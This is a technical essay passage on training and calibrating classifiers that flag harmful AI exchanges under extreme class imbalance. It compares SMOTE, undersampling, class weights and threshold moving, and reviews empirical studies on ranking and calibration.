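SMOTE creates harmful examples that nobody observed. Intharah and colleagues restate the original rule from 2002. It picks a harmful example $x_i$, picks one of that example's five nearest harmful neighbours, $x_j$, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \sim U(0,1)$$

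If the two examples are (2, 4) and (6, 2) and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the new example is (3, 3.5). The rule works only on numerical examples, so for text the developers would have to interpolate between activations or some other numerical representation of the content.

Collecting new harmful exchanges may add subjects or disguises that no earlier example contained. Writing new examples from a policy, as Anthropic did for its biology classifier, also adds content. Copying or reweighting existing examples adds no content, and SMOTE only interpolates between them.

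In theory, repeating an example 99,999 times is equivalent to giving it 99,999 times the weight. The two can differ in practice because neural networks learn in small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. In batches of 1,000 exchanges from the invented service, a harmful exchange appears in about one batch in 100, and with balancing weights it outweighs all the other examples in that batch combined. With resampling, harmful examples appear constantly and each carries normal weight. The average step is the same either way, but the steps vary much more with reweighting. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) analyses this difference and favours resampling.

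### The shift in log-odds

Take a large pile of exchanges that look identical to the classifier, of which a share $p$ are harmful. Undersampling keeps all the harmful ones and a fraction $\beta$ of the harmless ones. What remains is a share $p + \beta(1-p)$ of the original pile, so the probability of harm in the new training set is

$$p_s = \frac{p}{p + \beta(1-p)}$$

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive this formula from Bayes' rule. It is easier to read as odds, where undersampling simply divides by $\beta$:

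$$\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} = \frac{1}{\beta} \times \frac{p}{1-p} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \log\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\beta$$

Since $\beta$ is less than 1, $-\log\beta$ is positive. Every exchange's log-odds rise by that amount, so the ranking of exchanges stays the same.

Oversampling the harmful examples so that each appears $r$ times raises the odds by a factor of $r$, the same effect as keeping one harmless example in $r$.

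For class weights, suppose harmful examples have weight $w_1$ and harmless ones $w_0$, and the classifier gives our pile the score $s$. With the usual logarithmic loss, the pile's average contribution to the training loss is

$$-\,w_1\,p\,\log s \;-\; w_0\,(1-p)\,\log(1-s)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $s/(1-s) = (w_1/w_0) \times p/(1-p)$. This is the undersampling formula again, with $\beta = w_0/w_1$.

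In a linear probe, whose score is $\sigma(w^\top\psi + b)$, a change in the constant $b$ can account for the whole shift, with no change to the learned weights. *Equity-Directed Bootstrapping* (2021) states that in logistic regression, which has the same form, unequal sampling rates require adjusting only the intercept, and that changing the intercept is equivalent to changing the threshold.

Balancing the classes at the invented service means setting $\beta = 1/99{,}999$, which raises the log-odds by about 11.5. The table shows probabilities at the natural rate and the scores the same exchanges would get after training on balanced classes.

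| Probability at the natural rate | Score after half-and-half training |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.09 |
| 0.00001 (the base rate) | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.9990 |
| 0.5 | 0.99999 |

An operator whose costs imply a threshold of 0.001 on natural-rate scores should therefore use about 0.99 on the balanced scores, which gives the same decisions.

Balanced scores are convenient because they convert easily to likelihood ratios. With equal numbers in each class, the odds before looking at the content are 1 to 1, so the odds in the score equal the likelihood ratio. A balanced score of 0.99, for example, means a likelihood ratio of about 99. But most of the useful thresholds lie between 0.99 and 1. If a log stored balanced scores to two decimal places, every exchange with a natural-rate probability above about 0.002 would have a score of 1.00, so a probability of one in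 400 would look the same as nine in ten.

### Turning balanced scores back into probabilities

An operator who knows $\beta$ can run the formula backwards:

$$p = \frac{\beta\,p_s}{1 - (1-\beta)\,p_s}$$

In *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015) also examine how undersampling biases a classifier's probabilities, through both theory and experiments.

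Often the operator knows only the share of harmful examples in the training set, $\pi_t$, and has some estimate of the share in live traffic, $\pi$. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a correction for any number of classes. With two classes it amounts to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_s}{1-p_s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}$$

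Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges gives an exchange a score of 0.99, which means odds of 99 to 1 that it is harmful. If only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful in actual use, multiplying those odds by 1/99,999 corrects for the difference. The corrected odds are about 0.001, so roughly one in a thousand exchanges with that score is harmful.

The correction is exact only if each class has the same mix of examples in training as in live traffic. This holds when developers choose training examples by class label alone, but moderation datasets can easily break the condition. For example, a developer may add harmless requests that look dangerous, to teach the classifier the difference, or keep one request per topic to avoid repetition. The harmless examples are then no longer a random sample of harmless traffic, and no single value of $\beta$ describes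 how they were sampled. A developer therefore can't convert Llama Guard's scores into probabilities on another service just by knowing that 48% of the requests labelled for it were harmful.

If the operator does not know the live base rate, Saerens and colleagues propose an iterative method that estimates it without new labels. The method starts with the base rate in the training data, corrects every score on the new data, averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested it on artificial data with a small neural network trained on 500 examples of each class. When only 10% of the test cases belonged to the first class, the method estimated that share at 14.7% on average, and accuracy rose from 90.1% without correction to 93.6%. Correcting with the true share gave 94.0%.

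An estimate nearly five percentage points too high did little damage there. At the invented service, an overestimate of a tenth of a percentage point would be 100 times the base rate, and every corrected probability would be too high by roughly the same factor. The ranking would not change, as with any wrong value of $\pi$, but a threshold chosen from costs would be badly off.

With enough labelled live traffic, the operator can skip the formula and fit the correction directly. Platt scaling does this by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the true label from the classifier's score. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* describes the predictions of models trained on undersampled data as severely biased and discusses the limits of this popular correction. The exact correction, given by the formula above, is a constant shift in log-odds. A logistic regression can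 reproduce that shift if its input is the log-odds of the score, but not if its input is the raw score between 0 and 1.

### How many harmless examples to keep

Some software offers only a yes-or-no verdict at a fixed threshold, so the operator can't move the threshold and has to change the training set instead. Elkan worked out how. If the software uses a threshold of $p_0$ and the operator's costs call for $p^*$, the developers should multiply the number of harmless training examples by

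$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} \times \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

An exchange with probability exactly $p^*$ should get a score of exactly $p_0$, so putting those two values into the odds equation and solving for $\beta$ gives the formula. With the common default of $p_0 = 0.5$, the second factor is 1, so $\beta$ equals the first factor, which is the ratio of the two costs, $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$.

If an operator must use a threshold of 0.5 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag, the developers should keep one in every 1,000 harmless examples. That leaves about 10,000 harmless exchanges from the day's traffic beside the 100 harmful ones, so the training set should be about 1% harmful, not half.

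Elkan's formula gives the number of harmless examples to keep but not a method for reaching it. Developers can give the harmless examples less weight or delete some, as long as they don't change the distribution of content among them. Deleting by a fixed rule reduces random variation but can introduce bias. If developers kept only the shortest harmless exchanges, for instance, the classifier might learn that long exchanges are harmful.

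Few people who balance their data do this calculation. Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016) note in *Reviving Threshold-Moving* that rebalanced classifiers normally keep the 0.5 threshold. After training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, that threshold is equivalent to a likelihood ratio cutoff of 1. At the invented service, this cutoff is appropriate only if a miss is about 100,000 times as bad as a false flag. If 1% of harmless exchanges look more like harmful traffic than harmless traffic to the classifier, the system would raise about 100,000 false flags a day to catch at most 100 harmful exchanges.

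The reverse mistake is to count the cost ratio twice. An operator may balance the training data because misses are serious, then set the threshold at 0.001 for the same reason. On balanced scores, that threshold flags any exchange whose likelihood ratio exceeds 0.001. The system would flag much of its ordinary traffic, which would be right only if a miss were 100 million times as bad as a false flag.

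Even a correctly chosen training mix is right for only one threshold. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of learning when only some positive cases have labels, warns that rebalancing suits classification at a given threshold but does not give unbiased probabilities. If the operator later decides that a miss is 5,000 times as bad as a false flag, it must retrain the classifier or work out a new threshold anyway. Collell and colleagues see the ability to adjust after training, whenever the costs change, as a major advantage of moving the threshold.

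### The argument that resampling is unnecessary

If resampling only moves every log-odds by a constant, it is fair to ask why anyone should bother. The argument against it has three premises:

1. Training on examples at their natural rate extracts all the information about the two classes that the model can learn.
2. Changing the class mix changes only the prior odds of harm. The likelihood ratio of each exchange's content stays the same.
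3. The system uses the score only by comparing it with a threshold.

The resampled classifier therefore ranks exchanges exactly as the original does, so any threshold on the new scores has a matching threshold on the old ones that flags the same exchanges. The operator has the same choice of detection rates and false positive rates with either classifier. Elkan reaches much the same practical conclusion and recommends training on the data as given, then choosing the threshold from the estimated probabilities. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, likewise conclude that rebalancing the class proportions alone cannot improve performance, which they measure by the detection rate achievable under each limit on the share of flags that are wrong.

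The premise about prior odds is a theorem for undersampling, oversampling and class weights if developers select or weight examples by class alone. Elkan stresses that his version concerns true probabilities and doesn't depend on how a classifier estimates them. The theorem is therefore very general, but it can't guarantee anything about two classifiers trained on finite data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that undersampling spreads out the low probabilities, which makes them easier to rank, but the smaller training set makes every estimate noisier. Either effect can be larger.

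The assumption that a system uses scores only through a threshold is an idealisation. It still holds if logging, blocking and review each have a threshold, because the operator can convert each one separately. It fails if the system does arithmetic on the scores before applying a threshold. Suppose an operator ranks two-exchange conversations by their average score. The first conversation's exchanges have natural-rate probabilities of 0.0002 each, and the second's have 0.001 and 0.000001. At the natural rate, the second conversation ranks higher, with an average of about 0.0005 against 0.0002. After half-and-half training, the first ranks higher, with an average of about 0.95 against 0.54. Averaging log-odds instead would keep the order the same, because the constant shift raises both averages equally.

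The weakest premise is that training at the natural rate extracts everything useful from the data. This is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends on the learner. Elkan gives theoretical reasons to expect it of Bayesian classifiers, which model each class separately and use the class mix only to estimate the base rate. He also shows that the mix usually has little effect on how a decision tree grows. It can matter more in pruning, the later step that removes unhelpful branches. When one class is rare, the widely used program C4.5 often prunes the tree down to a single node that assigns every case to the common class. Such a tree gives every exchange the same score, so no threshold can separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Experiments are needed to show how often modern classifiers for harmful content lose information in a comparable way.

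### Why SMOTE is not a pure shift in the odds

Undersampling, oversampling and class weights leave the mix of content within the harmful class alone. SMOTE changes it, and with it the likelihood ratios.

Suppose the known harmful exchanges include a cluster about poisons and a cluster about breaking into computer networks, and that questions about laboratory software lie between the two in the classifier's numerical representation. These software questions make up 10% of harmless traffic and none of them are harmful, so their likelihood ratio is 0. If SMOTE draws lines between the clusters and puts 5% of the harmful training examples in this middle region, the ratio there becomes 0.05 / 0.1, or 0.5. Elsewhere, a rare kind of harm makes up 1% of harmful traffic and sits among another 10% of harmless traffic, for a ratio of 0.1. A classifier trained on the SMOTE data would rank the innocent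 software questions above the region with real harm, and moving the threshold can't correct that order.

SMOTE joins only near neighbours, which limits such accidents when harmful examples are plentiful. But with the usual five neighbours, each example in a cluster of five or fewer has at least one neighbour outside the cluster. A hundred harmful exchanges spread over a few dozen kinds of harm would contain many clusters that small.

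SMOTE also pulls the harmful class inwards. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) notes that SMOTE's synthetic points can't fall outside the convex hull of the real distribution, which is the smallest region without dents that contains every possible harmful example. Interpolation also reduces the spread within that region. If SMOTE paired each example with a random harmful example, the synthetic points would have two-thirds of the original variance, because $E[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2] = 2/3$. SMOTE pairs each example with a near neighbour instead, so the variance falls by less.

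These distortions fade with more data. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* proves that SMOTE's samples converge to the true distribution of the rare class when the number of neighbours becomes small relative to the number of examples. *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) also finds that they converge with large samples, and faster with fewer neighbours. SMOTE therefore behaves much like ordinary oversampling when there are many harmful examples, and a threshold can do the same job. When there are few, it does change the ranking, but it does so by assuming that whatever lies between two harmful exchanges is also harmful. That may be a useful guess in some domains and a poor one in others. Guéneau and colleagues place synthetic examples more deliberately, close to the boundary between the classes, where a change in the ranking affects the most decisions.

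The correction for balanced training should therefore fail on SMOTE, and one test suggests it does. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) applied the correction to classifiers that combine many small decision trees, trained with SMOTE on five public datasets. It raised the average calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression, which uses held-out labelled data to fit a rising curve from scores to observed frequencies, reduced the error to 0.026.

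Liu attributes the failure to SMOTE's effect on the distribution of the rare class but calls this a hypothesis. The comparison doesn't include an undersampled classifier, on which the correction should work, so the tree-based learner could be part of the cause. On the paper's largest dataset, the calibration error averaged 0.123 after undersampling and 0.050 after random oversampling, although in theory both methods should shift the scores equally because they balance the classes without altering the content of either. This difference also suggests that the learner contributes. Whatever the cause, an operator who has trained with SMOTE can't rely on the correction formula and needs labelled live traffic to turn the scores back into probabilities.

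## Experiments that compare thresholds with resampling

If rebalancing the training data mainly shifts a classifier's scores, it should help when the threshold is fixed at 0.5 but help much less when the operator can choose the threshold. In tests on tabular data, where each case is a row of values such as a patient's age and blood pressure, this held for most kinds of classifier. Small neural networks were the main exception, which matters because guard models are also neural networks.

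### Fixed and tuned thresholds

Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, trained seven kinds of classifier on 73 datasets, each with a rare "positive" class. They compared no balancing with random oversampling, SMOTE and three SMOTE variants. For classifiers trained without balancing, they also tuned the threshold to maximize F1 on held-out data. The table gives the mean F1 on separate test data.

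| Classifier | No balancing, threshold 0.5 | Best balancing method, threshold 0.5 | No balancing, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| Support vector machine | 0.366 | 0.483 | not possible |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.477 | 0.471 |
| AdaBoost | 0.454 | 0.497 | 0.482 |
| LightGBM | 0.398 | 0.514 | 0.504 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.532 |

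At a fixed threshold of 0.5, balancing helped all seven classifiers. For the bottom five, all built from decision trees, tuning the threshold helped about as much as balancing. Tuning also took less computation, because the classifier needed training only once.

Elor and Averbuch-Elor then also tuned the threshold for classifiers trained on balanced data. Balancing still helped only the neural network and the support vector machine. Their support vector machine output labels without scores, so it had no threshold to tune. Only the neural network therefore provides evidence that balancing helps a classifier whose threshold has been tuned. That network was the weakest of the seven classifiers, and its results varied a lot between repeats.

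A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Abdelhamid and Desai (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, tested 15 kinds of classifier on 30 datasets in which 1% to 15% of cases were positive. Mean F1 was 0.556 with no treatment, 0.594 with class weights, 0.605 with SMOTE and 0.617 with a tuned threshold. The difference between SMOTE and the tuned threshold was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The best method varied by dataset, with the tuned threshold first on 12 of the 30 and SMOTE first on 9. Abdelhamid and Desai did not combine the treatments, so their results can't show whether SMOTE adds anything once the threshold is tuned.

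Earlier researchers often found larger benefits from SMOTE, perhaps partly because of how they chose its settings. Trying many settings on the test data gives a method many chances to score well by luck. Elor and Averbuch-Elor tried 20 combinations of settings for SMOTE, such as how many neighbours to use and how many examples to create. When they picked the combination with the best test results, SMOTE and its variants considerably improved every classifier's ranking of cases. When they picked it on separate data, as an operator would have to, the improvement disappeared for XGBoost and CatBoost.

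### What SMOTE adds to a tuned threshold

Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, tuned the threshold both with and without SMOTE. The study covered 2,025 trained models across 45 tasks and four kinds of classifier. Tuning alone raised F1 by 0.059 on average, and SMOTE with tuning raised it by 0.076. SMOTE therefore added about 0.017 on top of tuning, but this average combines large differences between classifiers.

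| Classifier | F1 gain from tuning alone | F1 gain from SMOTE and tuning | Added by SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 | 0.135 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 | −0.009 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 | −0.021 |
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 | −0.039 |

SMOTE's average benefit came entirely from the neural network. For the other three classifiers, adding SMOTE to a tuned threshold slightly lowered F1. Musayev describes SMOTE as beneficial for random forests too, but that claim rests on comparing SMOTE plus threshold tuning against no treatment.

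Other results for neural networks are mixed. Abdelhamid and Desai tested two networks, and both scored slightly higher with a tuned threshold (0.618 and 0.622) than with SMOTE (0.611 and 0.617). In the clinical study described below, a neural network trained on survey data from about 250,000 people ranked cases less accurately after SMOTE. The results may differ because rebalancing helps a network that has too little data or has trained badly.

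The benefit also doesn't seem to depend on SMOTE's synthetic examples. In Elor and Averbuch-Elor's results, repeating the positive cases raised the neural network's F1 from 0.188 to 0.398, almost as much as SMOTE did. The gain may come just from training on positive cases more often.

Gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, can also fail when positives are very rare. Musayev separately tested it on a well-known set of 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. Without any treatment, gradient boosting reached an F1 of 0.589, and tuning the threshold added 0.057. With both SMOTE and tuning, F1 reached 0.842. AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, rose from 0.791 to 0.972. Changing the threshold cannot affect AUROC, so this improvement in ranking came from resampling.

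The random forest had the opposite result on the same payments. Its F1 was highest with no treatment, at 0.861, compared with 0.859 with a tuned threshold and 0.838 with SMOTE and tuning. Across the 45 tasks, however, random forests gained more from threshold tuning than any other classifier. Musayev uses this reversal to argue that results from a single dataset are a poor basis for general advice.

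### When tuning helps most

In the 45 tasks, tuning slightly reduced F1 when there were fewer than 5 negatives per positive. It raised F1 by 0.120 when there were between 15 and 40, but by only 0.045 when there were more than 100. Musayev suggests that tasks in this last group have too few positive cases to choose a stable threshold, but didn't test this explanation.

The tasks may be a better explanation. Thirty of the 45 are synthetic, including every task with more than 21 negatives per positive, and the 15 real ones come from only three sources (handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine). Musayev created the synthetic tasks with a standard function, *make_classification*, and requested as many as 1,000 negatives per positive, but no task had more than 178. By default, the function gives 1% of cases a random label, which would turn a requested ratio of 1,000 into roughly 170. If Musayev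 kept that default, about five in six positives in the most extreme tasks are mislabelled negatives that no classifier could learn to detect. The weaker gain would then be poor evidence about real events that are equally rare.

Musayev also found that calibration error did not predict when tuning was worthwhile. Across 540 trained models, the correlation between expected calibration error and the gain in F1 was −0.087. The neural network had by far the worst calibration error and gained the least from tuning.

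Even a perfectly calibrated classifier usually needs a threshold below 0.5 to maximise F1, so tuning corrects an unsuitable default whether or not the scores are accurate probabilities. An operator who sets the threshold according to how harmful false positives and false negatives are still needs calibrated scores, and the experiment doesn't test thresholds set this way.

### Results that depend on the metric

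Whether SMOTE appears to work depends heavily on how researchers measure success. Intharah and colleagues ran their own benchmark, comparing SMOTE with no resampling on 110 datasets with six kinds of classifier. SMOTE could not run on four of the datasets because they had too few positive cases, which left 636 pairs of dataset and classifier.

| Metric | Pairs in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
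| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
| AUPRC | 34.3% |

G-mean is $\sqrt{d(1-f)}$, where $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false positive rate. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. SMOTE did well on G-mean and F1, which depend on the threshold. It did no better than chance on AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. It usually did worse on AUPRC. Shifting the scores while keeping the threshold fixed would produce roughly these results.

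G-mean is a particularly poor metric for an operator with very rare positives. At the invented service, the lower threshold catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of harmless ones, for a G-mean of 0.948. A threshold that caught 95% of harmful exchanges and flagged 5% of harmless ones would score higher, at 0.950, even though it would raise about 490,000 more false flags a day to catch five more harmful exchanges.

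Intharah and colleagues also compared SMOTE with a tuned threshold for two strong classifiers, random forests and gradient boosting. The tuned threshold gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher, but this comparison favours tuning because they chose that threshold to maximise G-mean and kept the threshold at 0.5 for SMOTE. AUROC and AUPRC avoid this problem because they don't depend on a single threshold. SMOTE made no significant difference to AUROC with either classifier, and it slightly lowered AUPRC with random forests. Class weights performed about the same as SMOTE.

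The main evidence for oversampling is Kovács's 2019 benchmark of 85 methods on 104 datasets. Intharah and colleagues report that in that benchmark, SMOTE did better on average than no oversampling for all four classifiers and all four metrics. For example, average AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.900 with a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 with a decision tree.

Kovács did not include class weights, tuned thresholds or strong ensembles (classifiers that combine many models). The lack of tuned thresholds could explain the gains in F1 and G-mean, but not those in AUROC, which are more likely due to the choice of classifiers. Elor and Averbuch-Elor also found that SMOTE improved the ranking of decision trees and support vector machines, while CatBoost ranked cases slightly better without it. They add that Kovács chose settings based on their test results, which would make the gains look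 larger. The two benchmarks are therefore compatible, since oversampling can improve a weak classifier's ranking but there is little evidence that it improves a strong one's.

Papers that propose new resampling methods rarely show whether resampling works better than simple alternatives, such as moving the threshold or weighting the classes, because they usually don't test them. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 empirical studies and found that only three compared their method with moving the threshold and only one with plain class weights. Of the 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported that their own was the best overall. The exception was the study that tested class weights, which was also the only one whose researchers registered their plan in advance.

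Some published gains from resampling are errors caused by applying SMOTE before separating the test data. SMOTE can then place synthetic training examples between real test examples, so the classifier is in effect trained on part of the test data. Intharah and colleagues estimate, from a random sample of papers that apply SMOTE to practical problems, that 37% resample before splitting the data. They also cite an investigation of more than 20 studies on predicting premature birth, in which near-perfect results fell sharply when the investigators split the data first.

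### The cost in calibration

Resampling has a clearer effect on predicted probabilities. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed in 2022 that undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made logistic regression strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome. Resampling did not improve AUROC, and moving the threshold balanced false positives and false negatives just as well.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for real medical predictions, using eight kinds of model and ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. They resampled the training data so that each class had the same number of examples. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. In one task, where 4% of people had undiagnosed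 diabetes, undersampling left one model's AUROC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184.

Andersen and colleagues also report each model's calibration intercept, which allows a direct check of the theory. The intercept is roughly the constant that would correct the predictions if added to the log-odds of each one. Balancing should produce an intercept of $-\log(\text{negatives}/\text{positives})$, using the counts in the original data. The table compares that value with the intercepts measured after resampling for six models whose intercepts were close to zero beforehand.

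| Task and model | Predicted | Undersampling | Random oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima Indian women, logistic regression | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.67 |
| Elevated ketones, logistic regression | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
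| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, gradient boosting | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |

Undersampling moved the intercept by about the predicted amount in all six models. The other two methods did the same with logistic regression. The formula's predictions were not always accurate. For example, when XGBoost predicted weekly episodes of low blood sugar, all three methods produced an intercept of about −1 instead of the predicted −2.2.

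In theory, random oversampling should have shifted gradient boosting's scores on the intensive care data as much as undersampling did, but the intercept moved less than a third as far. The trees may isolate the repeated examples in small branches, leaving other scores almost unchanged. This supports the suspicion that the tree-based learners were part of the reason the correction formula failed in Liu's SMOTE experiment.

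Liu also measured calibration error, which averaged 0.052 across five datasets without resampling, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with random oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. The worst case was a dataset with 34 positives among 2,417 cases, or 70 negatives per positive, where undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395.

Liu attributes most of that increase to the size of the training set, which undersampling had cut to about 50 examples. As a check, Liu trained a model on a balanced random sample of the same size and got almost the same error. But both samples were half positive, so the check can't separate the effect of the small training set from that of the changed class mix. The class mix alone could cause an error this large, since a classifier that scored every case 0.5 when only 1.4% were positive would have a calibration error of 0.486.

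Recalibrating the SMOTE models with Platt scaling on held-out data reduced their average error from 0.061 to 0.021, below the 0.052 of the models trained without resampling. Liu did not recalibrate those models, so the comparison doesn't show that SMOTE with recalibration is better than recalibration alone. Liu also did not recalibrate the undersampled models, which needed it most. Simulations by Carriero and colleagues, cited by Andersen and colleagues, found that recalibration could not fully correct the damage from resampling.

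Recalibration also uses up scarce examples. Liu set aside 30% of the training data for it, which would include about eight positives in the dataset with 34. Only an operator who sets thresholds from costs needs to recalibrate.

### How far the results apply to AI traffic

None of these researchers tested a language-model safety classifier, and their datasets are far less imbalanced than AI traffic. The most imbalanced dataset in the benchmarks by Intharah and colleagues has about 970 negatives per positive, while the invented service has about 100,000 harmless exchanges per harmful one.

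Most guard developers also face a different choice from the one in the experiments, which compare training at the natural rate with training on a rebalanced set. At the invented service, a developer would have to label about 10 million exchanges to get 100 harmful examples at the natural rate. Developers therefore seek out harmful examples or write them. Without a labelled natural sample, the advice to leave the data alone is hard to follow, but the advice to set the threshold on live traffic after training still applies.

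Most of the metrics, such as F1 on mildly imbalanced data and AUROC over all thresholds, are also too coarse to show much about detection when the false positive rate must be 0.1% or lower. Musayev's results on card payments come closest to that requirement. At a precision of at least 90%, which on those data means wrongly flagging about 0.02% of legitimate payments, the random forest caught 82% of frauds without resampling and 78% with SMOTE. Gradient boosting could not reach that precision without treatment for the imbalance, but caught 63% of frauds with SMOTE. Because resampling affected these two models so differently on the same dataset, it is worth testing on the actual classifier, even if its average effect is small.

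The experiments' results should apply best to linear probes, since these have the same form as logistic regression. But SMOTE looks unpromising for linear probes because they take thousands of numbers as input. Intharah and colleagues examined datasets with far fewer input variables, with half of the entries that report a size having nine or fewer. In their test on five datasets with at least 100 variables, SMOTE improved AUPRC in only 9 of 30 comparisons. They also cite earlier work by Blagus and Lusa that found SMOTE less effective than random undersampling for most classifiers on data with many variables.

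The nearest comparison for fine-tuned guard models is TabPFN, a model pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Intharah and colleagues ran it on 38 tasks and found that SMOTE lowered its AUROC by a median of 0.017 and its AUPRC by 0.032. A pretrained model may need fewer extra examples because it has already learned much about similar data. The analogy is loose because TabPFN reads the training examples and makes its predictions in a single pass, while fine-tuning updates a guard model's parameters on every batch. A lack of harmful examples could therefore still hold back a guard model's training.

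An operator can test whether resampling improves its own classifier by training one version on the original mix of data and another on a rebalanced mix, then adjusting both thresholds until the versions flag the same share of live harmless traffic. Any difference in detection on the same harmful test cases is then due to the training mix and chance. If the operator leaves both thresholds at 0.5, the rebalanced version will probably catch more harmful exchanges even if it is no better at telling them from harmless ones.

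## When changing the training data improves detection

The case against resampling assumes that training on examples at their natural rate already extracts all the information in them. Statistical theory supports this assumption for simple models with enough harmful examples, and shows that developers can even discard most of the harmless ones. The assumption is less well supported for neural networks, and it doesn't cover examples that developers haven't yet collected.

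Developers who say they rebalanced a training set may have changed the share of harmful examples, chosen harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, or added kinds of content the old set lacked. Changing the share mostly shifts the classifier's scores. Choosing harmless examples this way can change how the classifier ranks exchanges, and adding new kinds of content can help it recognise harm it would otherwise miss.

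### The number of harmful examples sets the limit

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, worked out how quickly a logistic regression improves with more data when one class is very rare. In this theory the dataset keeps growing and the positive class becomes an ever smaller share of it, although the number of positives still rises. The main result is

$$\sqrt{n_1}\,(\hat\theta - \theta) \longrightarrow N(0, V)$$

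Here $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$ are the true and estimated weights, $n_1$ is the number of positives, and $V$ is a fixed matrix of variances. The typical error in a weight shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_1}$. The total number of examples is not in the formula, so halving the error takes four times as many positives, however many negatives there are.

Wang checked this by simulating data with one input variable whose true weight was 1.

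| Examples | Positives, on average | Mean squared error of the weight | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.061 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.027 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 0.007 | 0.08 |

A thousand times more data cut the squared error only about ninefold, close to the eightfold rise in positive examples. With so many harmless examples, the classifier's model of harmless traffic is already precise, and the remaining uncertainty is about harmful traffic. Intharah and colleagues note that earlier researchers attribute much of the difficulty of imbalanced data to overlapping classes, noise and a shortage of rare examples, not just to the ratio between the classes.

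Developers can therefore discard most negatives. Suppose the developers at the invented service keep all 100 harmful exchanges from one day and a random $m$ of the harmless ones. If the input variables barely separate the classes, Wang's formula gives the estimated weights a variance $1 + 100/m$ times what the full data would give. Keeping 100 harmless exchanges doubles the variance, keeping 1,000 adds 10%, and keeping 10,000 adds 1%. The developers could discard 99.9% of the day's harmless traffic with almost no increase in variance.

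The loss is usually larger when the variables separate the classes well, because a small random sample then contains few harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones. In a simulation with 100,000 examples and about 400 positives, Wang found a clear loss when the two classes were roughly equal in size, but almost none with more than about 10,000 negatives. Developers must still correct the scores for the missing negatives. They can do this by shifting the log-odds by a constant after training, which in large samples is at least as precise as giving each remaining negative a larger weight.

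Repeating positives adds no information and can make estimates slightly less precise. Wang analysed a form of oversampling that keeps each positive and adds a random number of copies, averaging $\lambda$. Even with weights that correct for the copies, the variance rises by a factor of $1 + \lambda/(1+\lambda)^2$, which peaks at 1.25 when $\lambda$ is 1. This happens because some positives get more copies than others by chance, so giving each positive the same number of copies would avoid the increase.

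These results may not hold for a classifier with very few harmful examples. Wang's theory assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as the number of harmful examples grows, but a linear probe can have thousands of weights and perhaps only 100 harmful examples to fit them. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) extends the theory to nonlinear models, including neural networks, but assumes that the data can determine a unique value for every parameter, which is usually false for large networks because they have too many parameters.

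Both papers also assume that the event stays unlikely whatever the input. Wang and colleagues note that this assumption fails for COVID-19, because infection was rare overall but likely for someone living with an infected person. It can also fail for harmful requests. For example, a detailed request for help making a nerve agent is probably harmful, even though such requests are very rare.

### Choosing harmless examples that look harmful

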